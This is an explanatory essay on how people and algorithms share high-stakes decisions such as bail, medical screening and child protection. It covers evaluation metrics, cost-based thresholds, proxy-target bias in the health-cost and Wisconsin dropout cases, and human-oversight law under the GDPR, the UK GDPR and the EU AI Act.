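# How people and algorithms should share high-stakes decisions

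## Why high scores on test data are not enough

In human–algorithm decision-making, a person and a computer system work on the same decision, and the person usually has the final say. A judge setting bail may see a risk score for the defendant, a radiologist may see a patch of a scan that software has marked as suspicious, and a social worker screening calls about possible child abuse may see an estimate of the danger to the child. An *algorithm* here is any such system, from a points-based score that a clerk could add up by hand to a large language model. *Advice* is whatever the algorithm shows the person, and the *joint system* is the person, the algorithm and the rule that combines their judgements into one decision.

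The techniques for building algorithms for high-stakes decisions come mostly from machine learning, in which programs learn patterns from past data. Machine learning researchers usually judge a model on its own, by its score on stored cases. This works very well for some problems, and the reasons it works there explain much of what goes wrong when models for courtrooms or clinics are judged the same way.

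### Benchmarks and leaderboards

To test a model, researchers split a dataset in two, train the model on one part (the training set) and hold back the other (the test set). They already know the right answer for every test case, so a program can compare the model's predictions with those answers and compute a single score. A benchmark is a dataset and scoring rule that many teams share. In the usual contest, as *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2023) describes it, organisers also state a problem, hide the test set and rank teams by score on a public leaderboard. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces the format's spread to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s. This shifted AI research from grand claims about general intelligence towards concrete problems with checkable answers.

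A test score is meaningful only if the test set was not used to develop or choose the model. A team that tries fifty models on the same test set and keeps the best one has selected partly for luck, so the winning score will overstate how good the model is. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over. Contest organisers approximate this by splitting the test set in two, using one part for the public leaderboard and the other for the final ranking.

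For the KDD Cup of 2012, a data-mining contest, the Chinese internet company Tencent supplied about 156 million training records from its search engine and asked teams to predict how often users would click on ads in another 20 million. The public leaderboard used 42% of this test set, and the final standings used the hidden 58%. *A Two-Stage Ensemble of Diverse Models for Advertisement Ranking*, by Wu, Ferng and colleagues, describes the top entry, from National Taiwan University. The team blended many models and used leaderboard results to choose the final mix, which is the reuse of test data that Hardt and Recht warn about. The reuse did no visible harm in this case, as the entry scored 0.8069 on the public portion and 0.8089 on the hidden one. The best single model had scored 0.7968 on the public portion, about 0.01 less than the blend.

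Raising a model's test score by a hundredth can be worthwhile when the model runs at the scale of a search engine. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system that Google was running at the time. Each search set off an auction among advertisers, which used both their bids and the model's estimate of the chance of a click. The system made many billions of predictions a day, and nobody reviewed them before they took effect. A bad prediction did almost no harm, since the user ignored the ad. Google also found out quickly whether the user had clicked, and the model learned from the result. Google's engineers could therefore score each prediction on fresh data just before training on that data, so they tested the model under nearly the same conditions as those in which it was used.

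In the best-known contest of the period, Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could improve the accuracy of Cinematch, its film recommendation system, by 10%. Entries were scored by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and actual star ratings. Teams could upload predictions once a day, according to *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, an article from Caltech, and only Netflix knew the scores on the portion of the data that would decide the prize. The winners reached a 10.06% improvement in 2009. Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that they submitted their entry 20 minutes before a rival team submitted one that matched it.

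Netflix never deployed the system that won the Netflix Prize. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), written from inside the company, calls rating error a "proxy question" that Netflix chose because it was easier to measure than good recommendations. Netflix did use two algorithms from the first year's leading entry. The final winner blended hundreds of models, and when Netflix's engineers tried some of its newer methods, they judged the extra accuracy too small to justify the work. By then the company also cared less about predicting star ratings and more about which titles to show a member, and in what order.

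Search advertising had a similar problem. *Predictive Model Performance* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports that at Microsoft's Bing search engine, gains on stored data sometimes shrank or even reversed once a model handled live traffic. Bing could deal with this easily by sending some real searches to the old model and some to the new one, comparing clicks and revenue, and dropping the new model if it did worse. Courts and hospitals can run trials too, but they have to be much more careful.

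### What the scores measure

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is the obvious score, but it is a poor measure when the predicted outcome is rare. Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019) give an example from pre-pregnancy check-ups in China. Doctors' judgements of which pregnancies were high-risk matched the outcome, a birth defect or none, about 80% of the time. Fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal, so a rule that called every pregnancy low-risk would have been right more than 95% of the time without identifying any of the abnormal births.

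Researchers therefore often report other measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The KDD Cup used this score. The F1 score applies once someone has decided how many cases to flag. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged cases that are positive) and recall (the share of positive cases that the model flags), or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low unless both are reasonably high. Calibration is a separate property, which means that a model's probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the cases to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability turn out positive.

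Two models can have the same score but rank cases differently. Suppose a child protection team has ten referrals, and in two of them a child is in danger. Model A ranks those two cases 1st and 6th, while Model B ranks them 3rd and 4th. There are 2 × 8 = 16 ways to pair a dangerous case with a safe one, and a model's AUC is the share of these pairs it puts in the right order. Under A, the case in 1st place outranks all eight safe cases and the case in 6th place outranks four, which makes 12 correct pairs. Under B, each dangerous case outranks six safe ones, which also makes 12. Both models therefore have an AUC of 12/16, or 0.75.

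Now suppose the team can visit only some of the families, and visits those at the top of the list.

| Visits possible | Children in danger found by A | F1 of A | Children in danger found by B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

Model A is clearly better with two visits, and model B is with four. The choice depends on how many social workers are on shift, which the test data doesn't include.

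F1 at least reflects the number of visits, but it has a value judgement built into it. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so a miss that leaves a child in danger counts as much as a false alarm that leads to an unnecessary visit. An agency would be very unlikely to choose that weighting on purpose.

AUC also does not measure calibration. As Yi and colleagues point out, it stays the same under any change to the probabilities that preserves their order. If a programmer halved every probability a model produces, the AUC would not change, but a doctor who treats patients above a 20% risk would treat a smaller group. McMahan and colleagues added a correction step to Google's system to bring predicted click rates into line with observed ones, because the auction uses the probabilities themselves. A person reading a risk score also needs probabilities that match observed rates.

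### What changes when a person decides

Bail, medicine and child protection lack almost everything that made ad clicks an easy case. Errors do serious harm, and the two kinds of error harm different people in different ways. Jailing a defendant who would have come back to court can take away that person's job or home, while releasing one who goes on to attack somebody harms the victim. A missed tumour is usually far worse than a needless biopsy, though enough needless biopsies do real damage too. Any benchmark score gives these harms relative weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately.

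Test data is also missing some outcomes. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have fled, a problem Kleinberg and colleagues had to work around in their study of bail. When an agency takes a child into care, nobody learns what would have happened at home. A test set of past cases with known outcomes therefore leaves out many of the cases that earlier decision-makers found most worrying, and a high score on the rest is weak evidence of how well an algorithm would handle them. Even the outcomes that can be observed may take months or years to appear.

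Test scores measure the algorithm alone, but in practice it works with a person. A model might be right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a doctor in 85, with no case that both get wrong. They would then disagree in 25 cases. The pair would get all 100 cases right if the doctor always chose the correct answer when they disagreed, but only 75, fewer than either alone, if the doctor always chose the wrong one. The model's score would be 90% either way. Real doctors will fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on what they see on the screen, how tired they are, and whether they have any way to tell good advice from bad.

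*From Accuracy to Readiness* (Lee, 2026) points out that accuracy, AUC and F1 cannot capture errors in which a person starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice from the model and switches to the wrong one. These metrics evaluate the model's outputs without accounting for how people use them.

### Meehl's comparison and the broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about whether people or formulas predict better long before machine learning models were ranked by test scores. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinical prediction, where an expert weighs information about a person in their head, with statistical prediction, where a fixed formula combines that information. Meehl had only about twenty studies to go on, and they mostly favoured the formula.

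Later work has been consistent with this. In a 1996 preface, excerpted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cited a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5% of which favoured the clinician. The decisions were often serious. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where a board decides whether to release prisoners after half of their maximum sentence.

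Meehl also gave the most famous example of when to let a person overrule a formula. A formula predicts that a certain man will go to the cinema. The clinician knows that the man has just broken his leg, a fact the formula does not include, and can confidently conclude that the prediction is wrong.

Meehl thought the broken-leg example did not extend very far. The Wikipedia article *Paul E. Meehl* summarises his argument: a broken leg is objective, easy to establish and very strongly tied to staying at home, and mental health professionals rarely have evidence that good. Simple arithmetic supports his caution. With a yes-or-no prediction, overriding the formula is right exactly when the formula is wrong. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a clinician therefore gains by overriding only in cases where the formula fails more than half the time. Even a mediocre formula does better than that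 in most cases, so the clinician needs to be good at spotting the exceptions, and a vague sense that a patient is different is probably not enough.

Meehl's tally compares the clinician with the formula when each works alone, but in most courts and hospitals today a person sees the formula's output and remains accountable for the decision. How well the two perform together has to be measured separately. It depends on how often a case includes a decisive fact that the formula leaves out (Meehl's "broken leg"), whether the person notices it, and whether they can avoid seeing such exceptions where there are none. Researchers therefore need to find out which algorithms work well with human decision-makers and how to design the collaboration. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the standard of complementarity, which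 is met when the interaction leads to better decisions than either the person or the algorithm would make alone.

### The same complaint about language models

This problem has persisted even as models have improved. Samu, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 recent works on decision support in *AI as Teammate or Tool?* and criticized part of the field for still concentrating on accuracy, F1 and speed while neglecting the people involved. Language models are still evaluated mostly with leaderboards, even though chatbots that score well on their own can be of little help to users.

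*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, is the fullest recent criticism of testing AI systems alone. It observes that researchers conventionally call a problem solved when a system working by itself beats a human baseline, and argues that they should measure how much better a person does with the system's help. Part of the paper concerns wages and the replacement of workers, but the argument that bears on decisions doesn't depend on that part. Current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, so a model gets little credit for responding with a clarifying question or "I don't know", both of which a doctor would badly want from it. The paper also cites Anthropic's usage statistics, in which an automatic classifier counts 52% of tasks as assisting a person, up from 47%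 in 2025. If that is roughly right, testing the model alone doesn't reflect the conditions of about half its use.

The main objection to testing with real participants is that recruiting people, getting ethical approval and running sessions takes far longer than running a program over a stored dataset, and developers want a result for every new version of a model. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this. They would keep standalone tests as a quick first screen, use simulated users while a design is still changing, and save studies with real participants for systems close to deployment. The simulated users seem to be the weak step for high-stakes work. Kulveit and colleagues concede that simulated users built from today's language models probably understate human biases and fatigue, but a high-stakes test would need to include people such as a tired clinician who accepts a wrong recommendation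 at the end of a shift.

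## Stating the decision, its costs and the outcome to predict

Before training a model, a design team has to write down what somebody will do differently because of its output. "Predict which defendants are risky" doesn't specify an action. A judge at a bail hearing can release the defendant outright, release them with conditions, set money bail or order detention. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, note that American courts use the same predictions of missed court dates to inform detention and to recommend supervised release. In Cook County, Illinois, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Needlessly jailing someone whom the law presumes innocent is much more harmful than requiring an unnecessary meeting with a counsellor, so the same score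 needs a different cut-off for each action.

### From costs to a threshold

Once the team has named the action, the costs of the two kinds of error determine how likely the bad outcome must be before anyone acts. Let p be the probability of that outcome if nobody acts, C_FP the cost of a false alarm (acting without need) and C_FN the cost of a miss (failing to act when there was need). Correct decisions count as costing nothing. Acting is a mistake only if the outcome was not going to happen, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of not acting is p × C_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

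(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 9, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. At a risk of 20%, acting costs 0.8 on average and waiting costs 1.8. At 5%, acting costs 0.95 and waiting costs 0.45. Only the ratio of the costs matters, which makes the threshold much easier to set, because people can often say that a miss is about nine times as bad as a false alarm even if they could never put a price on a child's injury.

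Low thresholds produce many false alarms even when the model works properly. Among people with a 15% risk, 85 of every 100 alarms will be false, but raising them is still the right decision. Staff who haven't been told this may reasonably conclude that the model is broken.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities. The Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, was built on data from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in the training data, so its thresholds lead to too much detention there (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023, *Against Predictive Optimization*).

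It is often unclear who chose the cost ratio. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the people who build a criminal justice algorithm sometimes set its cut-offs alone, and that sometimes a government agency sets them or shares the job. Other agencies start from a budget. If a programme has 50 places and 500 people are above the cost-based threshold, it will take the 50 with the highest scores. The threshold is still worth calculating, because it shows how many people the agency should help but can't.

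### When the records measure something else

A model learns from recorded outcomes, which often differ from the outcomes that matter. Police record arrests, but many crimes never lead to one. A child protection agency records repeat reports about a family, including some where the child was not harmed, and misses harm that nobody reports. Wang and colleagues call the outcome that matters the construct and the recorded one the target variable. They warn that when policing is heavier in Black neighbourhoods, a model that predicts re-arrest accurately will overstate the risk that Black defendants pose.

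The best-documented example comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to identify patients with complex illnesses for programmes that provide extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the next year's medical spending.

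The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. However, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because of barriers to getting care, distrust and discrimination. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swapping healthier White patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed, and the Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The usual precaution of leaving race out of the inputs was already in place.

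The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted cost and 26.7% of the top 3% by predicted chronic conditions. The top group in the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all spending, against 16.5% for the cost model, so judging the models by spending would have led to choosing the wrong one. Fazelpour (2024) argues more generally in *Disciplining Deliberation* that giving up some accuracy in a model need not make the decisions it informs less accurate.

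Adding a person at the end of the process is a poor remedy for predicting the wrong outcome. Here, doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band would have given 26.9%.

A textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, raises the possibility that the health system wanted to cut spending. In that case, the target matched the goal, and the objection is to the goal itself. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that saving money was part of the purpose. But they add that these programmes work mostly by preventing medical crises, so even a hospital that cared only about money might do better to predict avoidable costs, such as those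 from emergency visits.

Recorded outcomes also reflect what people did about the risk at the time. Wang and colleagues cite a model that rated patients with asthma as less likely to return to hospital because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A team deciding whom to treat needs to predict what would happen without treatment. Liu and colleagues explain that this requires further assumptions. The records must include whatever influenced the earlier decisions, and some similar patients must have gone untreated. Sometimes the earlier decision makes the outcome impossible to observe (the selective labels problem), as when a judge detains a defendant.

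### Aims the algorithm does not predict

Even a perfect prediction of the right outcome may cover only part of what a decision depends on. Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the error of judging or designing an algorithm as if the predicted outcome were all that the decision-maker cared about. Bail decisions are supposed to depend on a narrow set of risks, mainly whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, but sentencing also depends on culpability, remorse and what society thinks the crime deserves. A judge who gives a long sentence to someone unlikely to reoffend may agree with the risk score and be responding to how terrible the crime was.

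A partial check is to score the algorithm's choices on other outcomes the decision-maker might value. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that a New York bail algorithm trained only on missed court dates also did better than judges on re-arrest, violent crime and racial disparity. This makes it harder to explain the judges' choices by aims the algorithm wasn't trained on, although the judges may have had an aim that nobody measured.

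People who share an aim can still weigh the errors differently. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined this in the Chinese pre-pregnancy check-ups. Doctors with at least 300 diagnoses flagged an average of 23.6% of normal pregnancies as risky, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Individual doctors ranged from flagging almost no one to flagging almost everyone.

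Averaging such doctors can make them look less skilled than they are. Suppose a model can catch 50% of abnormal births while flagging 10% of normal ones, 80% while flagging 30%, or 90% while flagging 50%, depending on its threshold. A cautious doctor who catches 90% and flags 50% matches the model, and so does a less cautious one who catches 50% and flags 10%. On average, the two doctors catch 70% and flag 30%, while the model catches 80% when it flags 30%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the doctors they studied differed in skill as well as caution, so thresholds are only part of the explanation.

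Some of the aims an algorithm leaves out don't deserve protection. Feng and colleagues mention research suggesting that financial gain and fear of lawsuits sway doctors' choices. A design team should ask decision-makers which reasons they weigh, and the institution then has to say which of those it endorses.

### When no useful action follows

The threshold formula holds only if acting on a real case prevents all of the harm. If the action prevents only a share e of it, the threshold becomes C_FP / (C_FP + e × C_FN). With a cost of 1 for a false positive and 9 for a false negative, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25 if the action prevents a third of the harm. If e is zero, the threshold is 1, and no prediction justifies acting, however accurate it is.

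The effect also varies from person to person. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who has a high predicted risk of dropping out because they are about to move to another city. Tutoring would do more for a student who is failing. Suppose tutoring cuts one student's risk from 60% to 55% and another's from 30% to 10%. The first student would rank higher by risk but lower by benefit. Liu and colleagues accept that an institution may have good reasons to help the neediest first, but want it to make that choice openly. Estimating benefits is harder than estimating risk because it usually requires an experiment or strong assumptions. It also doesn't guarantee results. In one large pilot, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the job programme with the best estimated effect.

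The fullest test of what a good prediction achieves comes from Wisconsin's public schools. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the system's scores with the outcomes of about 215,000 students. The system sorted them well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

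To find out whether the label helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the cut-off. These students had almost identical scores, but only those on one side were called high risk, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would be the effect of the label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6).

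The label may have done nothing, or it may have done a lot of good, since five points is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The estimate is also weak evidence about students far from the cut-off. Still, nearly a decade of accurate predictions produced no clear evidence of benefit. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into help. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, which Liu and colleagues cite, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation by seven points. Students there got advising as part of the programme, whereas in Wisconsin each school decided how to respond.

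Individual scores may not have been necessary in Wisconsin. Its school districts are so segregated that, within a school, test scores and other personal details do little to predict who will graduate, and five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues argue that choosing students by the characteristics of their schools and districts would have worked just as well. They assume that help is equally effective for every student who isn't already very likely to graduate, and they caution against applying the finding to places like New York City. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that the school-level approach was also "much more actionable", since a state can direct money and training to a school.

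The department had picked its cut-off to balance the number of students in each category. If the cut-off had instead been set by weighing the harm of each kind of error, it would imply that a missed dropout is about three times as bad as a false alarm. There is no sign that anyone chose that ratio deliberately. False alarms can harm students too. A former student quoted in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) said of the high-risk label, "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them."

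### Whether to predict individual outcomes at all

Wang and colleagues think most of these problems are inherent in the method. They use the term *predictive optimization* for machine learning that predicts a person's future so that an institution can make a decision about that person. They tested eight consequential systems against seven objections: poor proxies, the gap between prediction and action, mismatched training data, weak accuracy, unequal error rates, the difficulty of appealing and the ease of gaming. They found at least partial evidence for every objection in every case. As an example of weak accuracy, the company behind one widely used sepsis predictor claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but a later study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show otherwise.

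Wang and colleagues mainly criticize the idea that some policy problems need only a prediction. Its defenders give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues say they have not come across a real policy problem like this.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had made the opposing case two years earlier. They argued that "algorithms fail because of shoddy construction", which people can fix. Their evidence includes a New York City bail tool that they helped to build. The old tool recommended release for 32% of Black defendants and 41% of White defendants. The new one recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%, using thresholds that the city set to avoid increasing missed court dates. These figures are recommendations reported by the tool's builders, so they are weaker evidence than outcomes would be. Judges'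 actual decisions brought back a three-point gap in favour of White defendants.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Like Wang and colleagues, Ludwig and Mullainathan complain that agencies allocate social programmes by predicted risk when they should use predicted benefit, that buyers can't tell good tools from bad, and that no regulator demands trials before deployment. They think better incentives and regulation would get these problems fixed. Wang and colleagues respond to such optimism by arguing that proper fixes need local data, experiments and years of waiting for outcomes, which removes much of the tools' appeal.

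The health-cost algorithm supports Ludwig and Mullainathan's view, since changing its target removed much of the bias. The Wisconsin case supports Wang and colleagues, because schools would have had nothing more to offer even with a more accurate model. Putting the burden of proof on developers seems right either way, but whatever method is used in place of a rejected algorithm needs scrutiny too. For example, Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team lost unexpectedly.

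### Questions to answer before training

Wang and colleagues turned their objections into a rubric of 27 questions, which developers can use to check their own systems, as the team explains in *AI cannot predict the future*. A designer who can't answer the following shorter list probably isn't ready to train a model:

- What will someone do differently for a person with a high score, and do they have the staff and money to do it?
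- Who bears the cost of a false alarm, who bears the cost of a miss, and how many times worse is one than the other? Who approved that ratio?
- Which recorded outcome will the model learn to predict, and for which groups is it furthest from what matters?
- Did earlier treatment change the outcomes in the data, or prevent anyone from seeing them?
- What else may the decision-maker properly consider, and will they know that the score leaves it out?
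- What evidence shows that the action works, and does it work best for the people at highest risk?
- Would a simpler rule, or more help for a whole school or district, do as well?
- What finding would persuade the team not to build the model?

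## Deciding what must be left to a person

An institution might keep a person in a decision because the person will catch some of the algorithm's mistakes. It might also believe that it owes the people it judges a human decision-maker who will explain the decision, hear objections and answer for the result. Only the second reason would remain if the algorithm were perfect. Designers need to know which reason they are relying on, because the two call for different evidence and often put the person at different points in the process.

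### Keeping a person for accuracy

The argument that human judgment improves accuracy rests mostly on exceptions like Meehl's broken leg, where the person knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks. People do sometimes correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites an evaluation of a child protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

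Most of the evidence Green collected is less encouraging. Judges in several American jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards White defendants with the same risk score. Some of these judges may have had legitimate aims that the score leaves out, but somebody should have to show that. London police made the opposite mistake of trusting the machine too much, judging live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

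The accuracy argument for keeping a person involved therefore depends on whether staff improve the algorithm's decisions. If they make those decisions worse, accuracy is a reason to remove them.

### Owing people a human decision

Some decisions have no correct answer for an algorithm to find. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, contrast guilt, which is a question of fact, with the length of a sentence, which depends on what punishment is for. They worry that judges who see a risk score will think more about the score and less about how much it should count.

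The obligation also covers procedure. Suppose a city stops a woman's housing benefit because its records wrongly list a second earner at her address. Even if the city rarely makes such errors, she needs to learn the reason and reach someone with the authority to accept her account and restore the benefit.

Woods, in *Robophobia*, thinks that much of the preference for human decision-makers is prejudice against machines, and that it leads to deaths. In studies Woods cites, patients preferred a human provider even after learning that the machine was more effective, and would pay significantly more for one. After a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Arizona's governor shut the programme down, but made no special announcement about the 1,010 people who died in crashes with human drivers in the state in 2018. That comparison proves less than Woods suggests, since Uber's test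 cars drove a tiny share of the state's miles. The medical examples are harder to dismiss. In one study, algorithms found disease that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients, so insisting on a human reader could harm the people it is meant to protect.

Solove and Matsumi disagree, arguing that human and machine decisions are too different to compare directly, because using a machine shifts a decision towards whatever is easy to measure. Saying that an algorithm outperforms a judge at sentencing assumes that everyone agrees on the goal of sentencing.

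Each side seems right about its own best examples. Everyone agrees that the question about an X-ray is whether it shows a tumour, and a patient gains little from having a less accurate human read it. Sentencing has no such agreed question. Solove and Matsumi also rely on the claim that machines can't make moral judgements, but that argument is weaker now that a language model can write a fluent moral justification for almost any criminal sentence. The argument that nobody can discipline a model or vote it out of office doesn't depend on how good models get.

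The obligation also may not require a person to decide every case. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise. A system can send out reasons automatically, and a person matters most when someone objects or when the decision depends on a contested value.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

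The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. In March, the digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a draft circulating among member states appeared to drop those changes. In October, the member states announced an agreed position on the wider package in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament come next, and the existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

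The EU's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*, official text as amended in July 2026). The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control.

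None of these duties applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way.

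In February 2026, Britain loosened its rule on full automation by replacing Article 22 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now automate most of its significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets those people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

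### What counts as "meaningful" involvement

An organisation could try to get around a law against "solely" automated decisions by paying somebody to click "approve". LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions under British law, notes that the GDPR's preamble defines "solely" as "without any human intervention", so even a token reviewer might be enough to avoid the restriction. European data protection regulators have partly closed this gap with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful. The new British text goes further by putting the test in the law itself. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

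The British text doesn't define "meaningful", although it lets a minister do so by regulation. The fullest current account is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Under this guidance, the reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the authority to change the outcome. The review must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement. In one example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a manager who reviews the record and then decides to issue a warning is meaningfully involved.

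The reviewer has to meet these criteria in every case. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Meeting the legal test therefore depends partly on staffing. A reviewer with 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and an organisation that can't provide more time would probably do better to admit that it is automating the decisions and provide the safeguards.

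How often reviewers agree with an algorithm is a poor measure of their involvement in its decisions. According to Green, some earlier guidance warned that if reviewers agree too often, regulators should treat the decisions as solely automated. But suppose an algorithm gets 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a reviewer, anxious to look involved, overrides it in ten. Even if the reviewer catches all five errors, the other five overrides make correct decisions wrong, so the total correct stays at 95.

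### Green's case against oversight rules

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasize human discretion and seven call for meaningful human involvement. Green argues that all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms, which, according to the evidence, people do badly.

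Restrictions on full automation don't affect most of the controversial tools, because a judge or caseworker already makes the final decision. When people have discretion to override an algorithm, they tend to do so in the wrong cases. Meaningful involvement requires them to understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against other considerations, but explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies also usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, yet they ask the same staff to spot its errors.

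The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias looks weak for similar reasons. Solove and Matsumi cite an experiment in which warnings about the limits of COMPAS, an American score for the risk of reoffending, had "no significant effect" on people's decisions. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on providers neglects two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it.

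Green's second complaint is that oversight rules make weak systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does is still open to the court's concerns about errors and due process.

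Oversight rules also shift blame from the people who adopt an algorithm to the people who are supposed to check its output. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The people who bought the system and kept it in use escaped most of the blame, even though the chief had previously admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

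Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, an agency would assess how much individual discretion the decision needs and how far rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm can be trusted.

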